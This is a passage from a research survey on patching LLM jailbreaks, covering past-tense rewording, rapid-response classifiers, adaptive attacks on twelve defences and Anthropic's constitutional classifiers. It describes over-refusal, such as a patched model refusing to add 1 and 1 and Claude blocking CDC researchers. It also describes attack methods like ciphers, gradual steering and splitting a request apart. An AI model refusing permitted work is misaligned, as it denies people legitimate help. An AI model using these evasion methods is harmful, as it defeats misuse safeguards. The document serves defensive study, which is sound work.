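| Paraphrased, first instruction | 37.6% | 8.4 | 68.7% | 3.3 |
| Paraphrased, second instruction | 35.9% | 8.8 | 71.4% | 1.6 |
| Errors in 1% of words | 26.9% | 9.1 | 51.7% | 2.7 |
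| Errors in 5% of words | 38.8% | 7.1 | 77.8% | 1.7 |
| Errors in 10% of words | 27.9% | 9.6 | 85.7% | 3.0 |

"Rewordings needed" is the number of attempts it took to find a version that did better than the original.

Every kind of rewording raised the average to more than two and a half times the original rate. Some of the changes were tiny, such as errors in 1% of the words, or four words in a 400-word prompt. These errors leave the character and the instructions unchanged, so a safeguard that recognised the technique should have remained almost as effective. The safeguard must have depended partly on the particular wording.

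The best prompt's results suggest that the patch was superficial. That prompt's success rate rose from 47.7% to as much as 85.7%, not far below the near-perfect rates of March and June, and an attacker needed only two or three tries. Attackers can choose which prompt to use, so the best prompt's success rate matters more than the average.

On average, even the most successful kind of rewording succeeded only 38.8% of the time, compared with 67.1% for the original prompts in June. The safeguard still stopped many prompts it had presumably never seen in that exact form, so it was harder to evade than a list of banned texts would have been. It also took an average of seven to ten rewordings to improve on an original prompt, which suggests that a single rewording often failed and that part of the gain came from repeated attempts.

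The reworded prompts did no better on average than plain questions, which the November version answered 41.6% of the time. They could still be harmful, because that rate comes largely from topics where the model answered without a jailbreak. The team did not break down the results for reworded prompts by topic, so the prompts could have worked well on malware, for example, while causing needless refusals on legal advice.

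OpenAI's safeguard probably belongs to the second of the five levels of response, which covers close rewordings of known prompts, although the safeguard missed some. This conclusion applies to one snapshot of GPT-3.5 and is based only on changes of wording, since the team did not invent new characters or stories for the old technique.

### Versions of 2024

*JailbreakRadar* (2024) repeated a set of attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks. Results for GPT-3.5 changed sharply on 16 February 2024, when the model was updated to the 25 January snapshot. Hand-written jailbreaks mostly stopped working, and so did most attacks that disguise the request, for instance by encoding it.

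Three automated attacks held up much better. PAIR and TAP repeatedly rewrite the request, while GPTFuzz automatically alters hand-written jailbreaks. GPTFuzz's success is especially informative because altered versions of hand-written prompts kept working after most of the originals had failed. The comparison is not quite even, because these programs base each new attempt on the model's earlier answers and so are more persistent than a person who pastes in a fixed text.

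GPT-4 serves as a rough control for the scoring. Its results stayed nearly the same throughout the test, with small declines for one developer-mode prompt and for requests in Base64. If the researchers had started judging answers differently, GPT-4's results should have changed too. General caution also doesn't easily explain the GPT-3.5 results, since a model that had become warier of harmful requests should have resisted PAIR as well. But the update introduced a new snapshot, so the results cannot separate a block on known prompts from other differences in how OpenAI trained it.

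*Robustness Over Time* (2023), later extended to 2024 models, compares model versions using GPTFuzz, PAIR, TAP and other attacks. The November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 resisted jailbreaks best. The January 2024 version was weaker, although according to *JailbreakRadar* it stopped most hand-written prompts. A falling jailbreak success rate therefore doesn't guarantee that the next version will keep the improvement, or that a model that resists well-known prompts will also resist newly generated ones.

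The latest snapshot in the comparison, GPT-4o of November 2024, scored higher than earlier versions of GPT-4o. The researchers expected this because jailbreaks had become so prominent that they thought OpenAI was bound to work against them. That guess is reasonable, but the higher score does not show whether OpenAI trained the model on known attacks, made it more cautious overall or repaired the weakness those attacks exploit.

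## Experiments that apply a patch and test its variants

Outsiders who test a company's chatbot have to guess what the company changed. Some researchers avoid this by making the patch themselves. They know which examples went into it, so they can test it on prompts they left out and compare the same model before and after the patch. But most of these experiments use small open models or a single classifier instead of a complete commercial product.

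### Harmful requests in the past tense

*Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) found that models which refused to explain how to do something harmful would often explain how people had done it in the past. GPT-3.5 Turbo reworded 100 harmful requests as questions about the past, up to 20 times each, and an attack counted as a success if any version got a harmful answer. GPT-4o answered 1% of the direct requests and 88% of the reworded ones, and a single rewording was enough 57% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 0% to 53%.

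These rates depend on which model judges whether an answer is harmful. With a judge based on Llama 3 instead of GPT-4, GPT-4o's rate was 65%. The choice of tense also mattered. Rewording requests as questions about the future succeeded on 61% of them with GPT-4o but only 5% with Claude.

The researchers also tried adversarial suffixes that an earlier team had tuned to the open model Vicuna. According to the Llama judge, the suffixes worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but on only 1% of requests to the newer GPT-4o. The past-tense questions worked on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% of requests to GPT-4o. Andriushchenko and Flammarion concluded that later models can be patched against known attacks and remain vulnerable to new ones. The suffixes are fragile, so their failure on GPT-4o is weak evidence of a patch. Still, whatever protected GPT-4o from them did not help against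 the past-tense questions.

The researchers then tried to repair GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it further on 394 past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal. They kept the other 50 requests for testing. To stop the model from learning to refuse everything, they mixed in ordinary conversations and varied how many they used.

| Past-tense refusals as a share of the training data | Ordinary conversations, approximate | Harmful past-tense requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
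|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 19,300 | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 7,500 | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 3,500 | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 900 | 0% | 61% |

The repair worked on requests that were not in the training data, so the model had learned something about the technique and not just memorised 50 requests. However, no mixture solved the whole problem. The model still answered about a quarter of the harmful requests when trained with the largest amount of ordinary conversation, and it refused at least a fifth of the harmless ones when trained with less. The researchers expected more data to improve this balance.

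The paper does not report testing the repaired models on questions about the future, which had worked on the original model for 25% of requests, so the training may have fixed only the past-tense weakness. The over-refusal figures are also incomplete, because the harmless requests resembled the harmful ones in topic but not in tense. A history student who asks how armies made explosives in 1915 might be refused more often than the table suggests.

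Andriushchenko and Flammarion class the weakness as mismatched generalisation, the second of the two causes that Wei and colleagues proposed. They cite other studies in which refusal training in English carried over to other languages. They guess that a model represents the same request similarly in English and French, but has to represent past and present differently. If so, a developer cannot easily predict from the wording which variants a patch will cover, since a translation looks like a much bigger change than a new tense.

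### Generating variants from one example

After a disclosure, a developer may have only one working prompt to learn from. In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng, Michael and colleagues, a team that included Anthropic researchers, tested whether a language model could supply more examples.

The procedure starts when the developer notices a successful jailbreak. A language model summarises the strategy behind it and writes similar prompts that ask for other forbidden things, a step the team calls "jailbreak proliferation". The developer then uses these prompts, along with harmless ones, to adapt a defence. In the main experiment, Llama 3.1 70B made 1,000 attempts to write new prompts for each strategy. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, screened requests to GPT-4o and two small open models.

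The team used six attack strategies and prepared an unseen variant of each, to imitate attackers who modify a jailbreak once it stops working.

| Strategy | What the defender saw | Unseen variant |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | A request that another model keeps rewording until it works | Adds translated words, stray characters and misspellings |
| ReNeLLM | A request hidden in a table or program to complete | Hides it in a paragraph to complete |
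| Skeleton Key | An instruction to attach a warning instead of refusing | Also prescribes how the answer should begin |
| Many-shot | A long series of examples in which a model complies | Uses more examples |
| Crescendo | A conversation that moves gradually towards the forbidden topic | Encodes the user's messages |
| Cipher | A request in a simple letter cipher or number code | Uses Morse code |

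Peng and colleagues compared five ways of using the generated prompts. The first trained Llama Guard further on them. The second had a language model write text patterns that matched the jailbreaks, then blocked any message that fitted a pattern. The third used a simple classifier on numerical summaries of the prompts. The fourth left Llama Guard unchanged but showed it the five most similar known jailbreaks each time it judged a message. The fifth added a safety reminder to the user's message.

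Further training of Llama Guard worked best. With one example of each strategy, it cut the success rate by an average of 99.6% for new attacks of the same kinds and 93.6% for the unseen variants. If half of the attacks in each group had worked before, 3.2% of the variants would still work, compared with 0.2% of the others. The remaining risk was about 16 times as high for the variants, though still low.

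With one example, text patterns also achieved more than a fifteenfold reduction against the strategies in the form the defender had seen. They lost much more of their effect on the unseen variants.

Without the generated prompts, the retrained classifier let through about 12% of attacks, averaged over familiar and unseen forms. With 1,000 attempts to generate prompts for each strategy, it let through about 1.3%. In the comparison without generated prompts, the team repeated the original example until the training set was equally large, so the improvement came from the variety of the prompts rather than their number. Replacing the weakest generating model with the strongest cut the attack success rate by about another 40%, although results did not improve steadily across the models in between.

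Some of the generated prompts did not ask for what they were supposed to. In one case, the model was told to write a jailbreak asking for a bomb but instead wrote a request for a household device that could warn neighbours of an emergency. Labelling prompts like this as attacks could teach a classifier to block harmless questions.

In the team's test, the retrained classifier refused only slightly more harmless requests than before. The test used ordinary, inoffensive messages from WildChat, a collection of real messages to ChatGPT, and the team set the classifier's threshold to keep its refusal rate on the training data unchanged. The harmless training messages also came from WildChat, which the researchers acknowledge probably helped. Few everyday messages look like jailbreaks, so the test gives little information about how often the classifier would refuse programmers who ask for help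 completing a script, a form that one of the attacks also takes.

The approach assumes that the developer can recognise harmful answers afterwards. Peng and colleagues suppose that checking answers thoroughly while the model is writing them would cost too much or make users wait, but that a later review will find the successful attacks. In their experiment, they treated another model's verdict as the truth. A real developer would get no example from an attack that its reviewers missed. The researchers suggest monitoring and rewards for people who report jailbreaks.

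Even a perfect review happens only after a jailbreak has succeeded once. Peng and colleagues therefore consider rapid response better suited to misuse that takes many exchanges than to cases where a single answer could cause serious harm. Developers can train classifiers from written rules about a subject instead of waiting for a first example. Peng and colleagues also warn that attackers who know how the defence adapts might design attacks around it. The researchers did not test this, because they fixed their variants in advance.

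### Detectors that keep learning

A developer can also retrain its detector regularly, without waiting for reports of new jailbreaks. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, tested this on 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. When they trained a detector on the first month and used it without retraining it, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

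They trained a second detector on the same month of messages but updated it every week. The current version labelled that week's messages, and the team trained the next version on those labels as if they were correct. With the threshold set to block one harmless message in a thousand, the updated detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks and the one without updates caught 95.8%. Training on human labels gave no better result. Even that rate of blocked harmless messages would be noticeable in a large service.

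If the first detector makes too many mistakes, self-labelling passes them on to later versions. When the team used only one week of human labels and allowed 1% of harmless messages to be blocked, the updated detector caught 97.5% of jailbreaks, slightly fewer than the 98.0% it caught without updates. With human labels throughout, it caught 99.8%.

The test was also easier than it may appear, because many of the same prompts recurred. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from only 76 prompts on a jailbreak-sharing website. Each day, the researchers drew ten of these, favouring those that were popular or gaining popularity, and combined them with different harmful requests. This is a reasonable imitation of people who copy jailbreaks from a website, but Piet and colleagues assumed that nobody was trying to evade the detector.

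Months of updates on human-written jailbreaks did little to help the detector catch automated attacks that were absent from the data. It caught 14% of the adversarial suffixes that produced harmful answers and 10% of the successful prompts from AutoDAN, another automated method.

The team proposed a second system that detects such attacks by their effect, starting with a harmful answer. It separates the suspected jailbreak from the request inside it, combines the jailbreak with ten other harmful requests, and sends them to a small model. If the answers contain at least five different kinds of harm, the system flags the prompt. It found 79% of the successful suffixes and 51% of the successful AutoDAN prompts. The system is too slow and expensive to run on every message, and it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts, so the researchers suggest using it to alert human analysts. It could also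 supply the first examples that rapid response needs.

In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) look for unfamiliar messages instead of harmful answers. They first showed that a fixed classifier can miss disguised requests. A version of Llama Guard blocked 72% of 100 plainly worded harmful requests, but only 50% when they were disguised with a role-play template, 20% when they were placed inside program code and 12% when they were encoded in Base64. Their own classifier measures how far each message is from the messages in its training data, and updates itself when the distance is large.

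The classifier needed a median of two small updates to reach its best performance against a new attack, though the slowest case took 38. After updating, it still scored 85% on familiar prompts, using a measure that combines missed attacks and false alarms. The method works for Base64, which looks nothing like an ordinary message, but a jailbreak in plain prose might not seem unfamiliar enough to trigger an update.

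### Harmful variants and harmless neighbours

Unlike these tests, PatchBench looks closely at the harmless prompts most similar to an attack. To build it, Canesse and colleagues sent 15,314 harmful prompts from public collections to eight open models and looked for answers that gave real, usable help. After automatic filtering and a check by hand, they kept 50 failures for each model, or 400 in total. Some of the prompts contain no trick and are just harmful questions that the model should have refused.

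For each failure, the team had a language model write 19 harmful variants: ten paraphrases, two translations, three versions with different punctuation, three with spelling or grammar mistakes and one with the capital and small letters swapped. The model also wrote ten similar but harmless prompts. Five keep the structure of the harmful prompt but ask for something innocent, and five use its most alarming words in an innocent question.

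The Harmful Neighbour Correction Score (HNCS) is the percentage of harmful prompts that the model refuses, counting the original and its 19 variants. The Benign Neighbour Preservation Score (BNPS) is the percentage of the ten harmless prompts that it does not refuse. For one failure,

HNCS = 100 × (harmful prompts refused) / 20

BNPS = 100 × (harmless prompts not refused) / 10

and the team averages each score over a model's failures. A model that refused everything would score 100 and 0. A perfect patch would score 100 on both.

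Canesse and colleagues used the scores to compare four methods that change a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads and writes. Researchers can find a direction in these numbers associated with refusing and push the model along it. AST does this for every prompt, while CAST does it only for prompts that resemble known harmful ones. AlphaSteer calculates a push that should vanish for ordinary prompts. AdaSteer adjusts the strength of the push for each prompt and can also push the model towards answering.

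These are the results for Gemma 4B, a small open model from Google. The last column shows its score on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Method | Harmful prompts refused (HNCS) | Harmless prompts not refused (BNPS) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 18.2 | 98.8 | 58.4 |
| CAST | 58.5 | 76.8 | 57.9 |
| AlphaSteer | 65.8 | 94.8 | 48.2 |
| AST | 87.1 | 28.4 | 41.2 |
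| AdaSteer | 87.6 | 86.7 | 54.4 |

AST and AdaSteer did equally well on harmful prompts, but the model refused about seven in ten of the harmless neighbours with AST and only about one in eight with AdaSteer. AdaSteer had made the model better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones, while AST had mostly made it refuse more.

The general-knowledge test, MMLU, did not reliably reveal this kind of damage. With CAST, Gemma lost only half a point on MMLU but 22 points on the harmless neighbours. With AlphaSteer, it lost ten points on MMLU but only four on the neighbours. Unchanged benchmark results therefore do not show that a patch did not affect similar harmless requests.

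The scores after patching should be compared with those before it, because the four small models in the main comparison already refused between 18% and 40% of the harmful prompts without a patch. Each model had answered the original prompt but sometimes refused a reworded version. AlphaSteer raised Gemma's score by 48 points, from 18.2 to 65.8. CAST raised the score of the open model Mistral 7B by 35 points, from 32.2 to 67.5, so its final score was slightly higher but its gain was smaller.

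The harmful variants are close rewordings, so a high HNCS shows that a patch reaches the second of the five levels of response, but not that it covers a technique. BNPS counts any answer that is not a refusal, even a useless one. This matters for a method such as AST, which also lowered Gemma's general performance. An automatic classifier identified refusals and agreed with the majority of three human judges in 92.6% of 202 cases.

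The exact results probably do not carry over to commercial chatbots. The four models in the main comparison had between 3 and 8 billion parameters. When the team repeated the test on Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion, the methods ranked differently. AST now let through 94.5% of harmless neighbours but stopped only 62.5% of harmful prompts. AlphaSteer stopped the most harmful prompts, 79.7%, but also did the most damage, with a BNPS of 74.8. A company could use such methods on its own models, but publicly described commercial safeguards rely mainly on refusal training and classifiers, which may fail in other ways.

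The trade-off itself also appeared when Andriushchenko and Flammarion retrained GPT-3.5 Turbo by an entirely different method. It appeared in OpenAI's own November 2023 version of that model too, which refused to add 1 and 1 when the request was placed inside an old jailbreak prompt. Computing the scores requires only prompts and answers, so outsiders could use the same kind of test on a commercial chatbot.

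### How far examples can reach

Whatever method a developer chooses, a patch learns from what its examples have in common, which may include more than the jailbreak technique. If every example in Morse code is harmful, a classifier can label them all correctly by blocking all Morse code.

Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe a method that Sangfor, a Chinese technology company that sells a safety classifier, uses to avoid this. When staff find a new jailbreak technique, such as putting requests into classical Chinese, they collect at least 30 examples. A language model turns these into rewriting rules and applies them to harmful requests from ten categories and to a similar number of harmless requests. Classical Chinese then appears in both groups, so the classifier has to learn to tell them apart by what the requests are about.

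For a new harmful subject, all the harmless examples are about that subject too. If the subject is gambling, for instance, they might discourage it. Unrelated harmless text would let the classifier succeed by recognising the topic alone.

Each update uses about 4,000 generated examples and takes 16 to 24 hours, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process it replaced. Ming and colleagues report that over two months from April 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without staff taking over. Sangfor employees co-wrote the paper and the company set its own standard for success, so this is weaker evidence than an independent test.

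Another approach is to train the model to identify the disguise. In *Beyond Surface-Level Detection*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2025) broke thirteen jailbreak techniques down into 21 basic operations, such as replacing words or translating them. They trained models to look for these operations and work out what the request was hiding, then rewarded them for finding operations that were not on the list. On one small open model, three attacks that the list largely covers succeeded 0.7% of the time on average. Four attacks that the team classed as unseen succeeded 4.2% of the time, compared with 92% without the defence. A perplexity filter, tested for comparison, made no difference to any of the seven attacks.

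Both defences stopped most of the unseen attacks, though these succeeded more often than the familiar ones, as in the experiment by Peng and colleagues. The detector that Piet and colleagues retrained every week missed most of the suffixes, which had almost nothing in common with its examples. A patch built from examples should therefore cover the same technique with new subjects and wording, provided the examples vary in both. It may also cover a modified technique, though less reliably, but there is little reason to expect it to stop an unrelated one.

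Over-refusal is harder to summarize because it depends so much on which harmless prompts the researchers chose. Refusals barely rose on the everyday messages in WildChat. GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals of harmless requests about sensitive topics rose from 3% to 22% once its training had stopped the past-tense attack completely. With AST, Gemma's refusals of harmless prompts written to resemble the attacks rose from about 1% to 72%. Harmless prompts like these make up a small part of ordinary traffic, so a developer who checks only the overall refusal rate could easily overlook the added refusals.

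## Defences trained on a whole category and attackers who adapt

Researchers tested most of the patches in these experiments against variants they had chosen in advance. Someone who wants a forbidden answer reads the refusal, changes the prompt and tries again. In 2025, researchers attacked twelve published defences this way and got past all of them. Classifiers that Anthropic trains to block a whole subject have done much better, though attackers have beaten some versions.

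### Why a fixed list of attacks is too easy

The easiest way to test a defence is to send it a collection of known jailbreaks and count how many work. This usually makes the defence look stronger than it is, even if the developer did not train it on those prompts, because people wrote them to beat other systems and nobody has yet tried to beat this one.

A low success rate is also less reassuring when attackers can keep trying. Suppose each attempt has an independent 1% chance of getting past a filter. After 300 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Real attempts are not independent, since a near-copy of a failed prompt will probably fail too, but an attacker who learns from each refusal can do better than one who doesn't.

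In an adaptive test, the attackers know how the defence works, design prompts to get round it and revise them as they see the results. The testers judge the defence by the best attack found. Security engineers have long worked this way because they assume an enemy will eventually learn the design.

Fixed lists of jailbreaks can still show whether earlier defences still work. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, its published report on the model's safety, says the company checked the model against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods, then ran new rounds of automated attacks.

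The same model can seem much safer under one kind of attack than under the other. AI4I's *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), from an Italian research institute, covers four families of automated attack and 7,826 harmful requests. Three judge models voted on every apparent success. Both models resisted most attacks, and fixed disguises almost always failed. Most of the successful attacks kept revising the prompt.

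Small changes to a picture can make an image classifier mistake one object for another, and researchers had already learned that training a classifier on a fixed set of altered pictures did not protect it for long. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) recall in *The Attacker Moves Second* that defences published at leading conferences regularly fell to variants of simple, known attacks. Training helped more when it generated new attacks against the classifier as it learned, but it protected only against the kinds of change it had covered. Nasr and colleagues cite Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) for the rule that a test without strong adaptive attackers is not convincing. They think tests of language models are now worse than tests of image classifiers were a decade ago.

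### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

The team, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, attacked twelve published defences. In most of their automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposed prompts, scored the results and used the scores to write better prompts. The researchers chose the method that seemed most likely to beat each defence. They also held an online contest with more than 500 participants.

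Only two of the twelve defences were tested against jailbreaks. The other ten are meant to stop prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads for a user, such as an email or a web page. The model then works for the attacker without the user knowing.

| Defence | How it works | Threat tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPO | Adds a safety instruction tuned against known attacks | Jailbreaks | 98% |
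| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Prompt injection | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Prompt injection | 96% |
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Mark the trusted text or repeat the user's request | Prompt injection | Over 95% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Screen text with a separate classifier | Prompt injection | Over 90% |
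| PIGuard | Screens text with a separate classifier | Prompt injection | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text stops a model from repeating a secret key | Prompt injection | Every case tested |
| MELON | Runs the task twice and compares the model's actions | Prompt injection | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the design |

The attack success rates originally reported for most of these defences were near zero. On a benchmark with ready-made attacks, the attacks succeeded 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign and as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching.

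RPO is close to what this report calls a surface patch. Its developers tuned its safety instruction against earlier attacks, and it can block a fixed set of them. But Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference in which types of attack worked with and without prompt-based defences like this one.

On a subset of the tests, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human contestants together succeeded in all of them. A developer that tests its defence only with automated attacks may therefore still overestimate how well the defence works.

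The results do not show how hard each defence was to beat, because the team deliberately set no limit on computing power. The program attacking the classifiers also received their confidence scores, which an ordinary chatbot user never sees. The classifiers were small models trained on known attacks and harmless prompts, except for Google's Model Armor, whose design is secret. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which the company trains differently, were not among the twelve defences tested.

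### Classifiers trained from written rules

Constitutional Classifiers start from a description of the forbidden subject, whereas the patches in the earlier experiments learned from examples of a jailbreak. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, call this description a constitution, and it lists the kinds of content to allow and to block. For instance, the rules on chemical weapons allow explaining high-school chemistry but not helping someone acquire restricted chemicals.

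A language model without safety training writes questions and answers for every category on the list. Software then translates and paraphrases them and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks, while another model generates further attacks. The developers add ordinary harmless text and train two classifiers on all of it. One classifier checks the request. The other estimates, after each token of the answer, whether the complete answer will be harmful, and the answer stops if the estimate passes a threshold. An attacker therefore has to hide the question from one classifier and the answer from the other, and still get a usable answer.

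Anthropic tested a prototype through HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay outsiders to find security flaws. It invited 405 people, and about 183 actively took part. They had two months to find a universal jailbreak, a single technique that would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers told them how the system worked and offered up to $15,000 for each report. An answer counted if it gave at least half the relevant detail that an unprotected model gave.

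The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (plausibly between about 3,200 and 7,400) and sent in 113 reports. No report contained answers to all ten questions. Nine contained answers to more than six, but many of these successes came from rewording a question until it seemed harmless, or from asking for very long answers that scored points with the automatic grader. When the team required as much detail as an unprotected model gave, no report met that standard on more than five questions.

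The prototype that achieved this was impractical because it refused about 44% of the requests people sent to Claude's website. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version for chemical weapons, with a longer list of permitted content and less sensitive thresholds. Its classifiers cut the success rate of a set of automatically generated jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%, even though the test included techniques that the team had kept out of the training data. Refusals on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which could be chance in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and running costs rose by 23.7%. When the team used the improved method to cover all the weapons in the original test, the system refused about 1.7% of ordinary traffic.

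The low refusal figures and the 4,720 hours of human attacks therefore come from different systems. For a week in February 2025, Anthropic let the public attack a version that guarded eight questions about chemical weapons. For the first five days, nobody broke through the defences on all eight. By the end, 339 people had spent around 3,700 hours and four had succeeded, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Another used a technique that Anthropic considered borderline because it had to supply parts of the final answer itself.

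The demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants could learn from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas someone trying to make a weapon could find out only by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. On a real service, it could have investigated accounts that kept triggering the classifiers and retrained them after a breach. Even so, the universal jailbreak showed that a broad set of training examples had not covered everything.

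### The successor of January 2026

Later testing found two kinds of attack that exploited the separation between the classifiers. In one, the attacker scatters pieces of a request through harmless text and has the model put them together. In the other, the model disguises its answer. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes similar discoveries by government testers in the United States and Britain, who had tailored their attacks to the company's defences.

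These attacks take time to find, and they also make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues had Claude Opus 4 answer difficult science questions in the scrambled forms that two such attacks require. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. An attacker who got past the classifiers might therefore get wrong instructions. But because the loss varied so much between attacks, the team thought new ones could probably reduce accuracy less.

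Their first change was the classifier that reads the request and answer together. It was harder to beat but needed 50% more computation. To reduce this, they put a small classifier in front of it, which passed on only the 10% of exchanges it flagged as suspicious. In the final system, the first check is a probe, a simple calculation on numbers the chatbot has already computed while writing, so it adds almost no computation. About 5.5% of traffic goes on to a larger classifier, and the system combines that classifier's score with the probe's.

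Paid attackers tried to get each design to answer eight questions about weapons. In this table, a serious breach means that a single technique got answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| System | Attack queries | Serious breaches | Breaches per thousand queries | Real traffic refused | Running cost (older pair = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
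| Older pair of classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Request and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe and larger classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The last column compares the classifiers' running costs with one another, not with Claude's. The refusal rate for the final system comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, during which the classifiers recorded what they would have blocked.

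Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one serious breach, which took 30 hours to find, and no technique that got the model to answer all eight questions. Four techniques had done that against the older pair of classifiers, after 27 hours on average. One had done it against the classifier that read requests and answers together, after 100 hours.

The improvement in cost and refusals is much clearer than the improvement in security. If the final system had been no stronger than the older pair, 198,000 queries would have produced about 3.7 serious breaches on average. Assuming that breaches occur independently, there would still have been about a 12% chance of seeing one or none. The questions and payments also changed between some tests. The data do support the more modest conclusion that Anthropic made the classifiers far cheaper to run without making them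 noticeably easier to beat.

Paid volunteers may not be the strongest attackers. Experts working outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

### Expert hours as a measure

Independent evidence comes mainly from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests companies' models, often before release. Its red team, which plays the attacker, records how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. Unlike a success rate, this measure accounts for the attacker's ability to keep changing the prompt.

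UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two unnamed systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes and a public jailbreak to get harmful answers about biology from the earlier system, but more than seven hours and a new technique to get them from the later one. AISI credits companies' added layers of protection, including Anthropic's classifiers and a form of safety training used by OpenAI, and faster repair of the jailbreaks that testers report. AISI has still found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested.

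The gain did not extend to all subjects. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), the head of AISI's red team, describes a model that took about five hours to break on biology but 10 minutes on other harmful requests. A jailbreak that fails on biology can therefore still work on a subject the company has protected less. Among recent models from different companies, the time needed to break them ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours, and more capable models were only slightly harder to break.

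The results from 2026 do not show another large increase. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI spent six hours developing a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 for cyberattack requests, including tasks in which the model acts over many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. Fable 5 also has classifiers, and CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that AISI found a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days.

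These times are hard to compare with those of 2025. Cyberattacks are a different subject from biology, and harmful requests about them are harder for companies to separate from ordinary work. The attackers have also improved. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the red team using a custom program to send one system thousands of automated questions until its safeguards failed. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Six hours with such tools may be a stronger attack than seven hours without them, so defenders could have made progress even if the times stayed steady.

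Davies himself calls time a rough measure. It depends on the expert's skill, on luck, and on whether a usable trick is already circulating. AISI expects novices to need far longer than its own staff.

Other tests have produced much more alarming results. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cisco researchers got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation. The highest success rate was 88%. Cisco sells products that protect AI systems, so it has an interest in showing that the built-in safeguards fail. Getting some information is also probably easier than meeting AISI's standard, which requires a technique to work across many requests and give answers nearly as accurate as an unprotected model's. Still, the finding suggests that gradual steering can draw out some material,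 and it should be repeated independently. The same article reports that Claude blocked researchers from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, during a hantavirus outbreak, so a chatbot can let through some dangerous material and still hinder legitimate work.

### Patch or repair

These results strengthen the objection that every repair is only a patch. AISI has broken every system it has tested, and Davies expects attackers to keep developing more sophisticated methods as defences improve. Nasr and colleagues compare defences with good encryption, which is secure in practice because breaking it would take more computing power than anyone has. A defence that a cluster of ordinary processors can break in a day is not secure in that sense.

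But few safeguards outside cryptography meet that standard, and delaying attackers can be very useful. UK AISI argues that strong protection on the most capable models gives governments and others time to prepare before the same abilities become cheap and widely available. Sharma and colleagues make a related argument about weapons, which take many steps to build. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, the chance of getting ten in a row is about 0.6%. They offer this only as an illustration, and it assumes that success at each step is independent of success at the others. That assumption fails for a universal jailbreak, which will probably work for the other steps once it works for one.

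None of the twelve defences counts as a broader fix under the conditions Nasr and colleagues set. Anthropic's later classifiers appear to be a broader fix for the weapons questions they cover, since paid attackers who could see what was blocked still rarely got through. These classifiers belong to the fourth of the five levels of response, which blocks a subject regardless of technique. Most of the figures come from Anthropic, but AISI's increase from 10 minutes to seven hours also suggests that heavy investment in one subject can make a substantial difference.

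That increase protects the public only while the jailbreak stays secret. Someone may spend seven hours finding a universal jailbreak, but anyone who then reads it online can use it far more quickly. AISI's expert needed only 10 minutes with a jailbreak that was already public. A developer with a broad defence therefore still needs to find and block individual jailbreaks quickly, but the defence should make new ones appear less often, which leaves more time to deal with each.

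## The Fable 5 repair of June 2026

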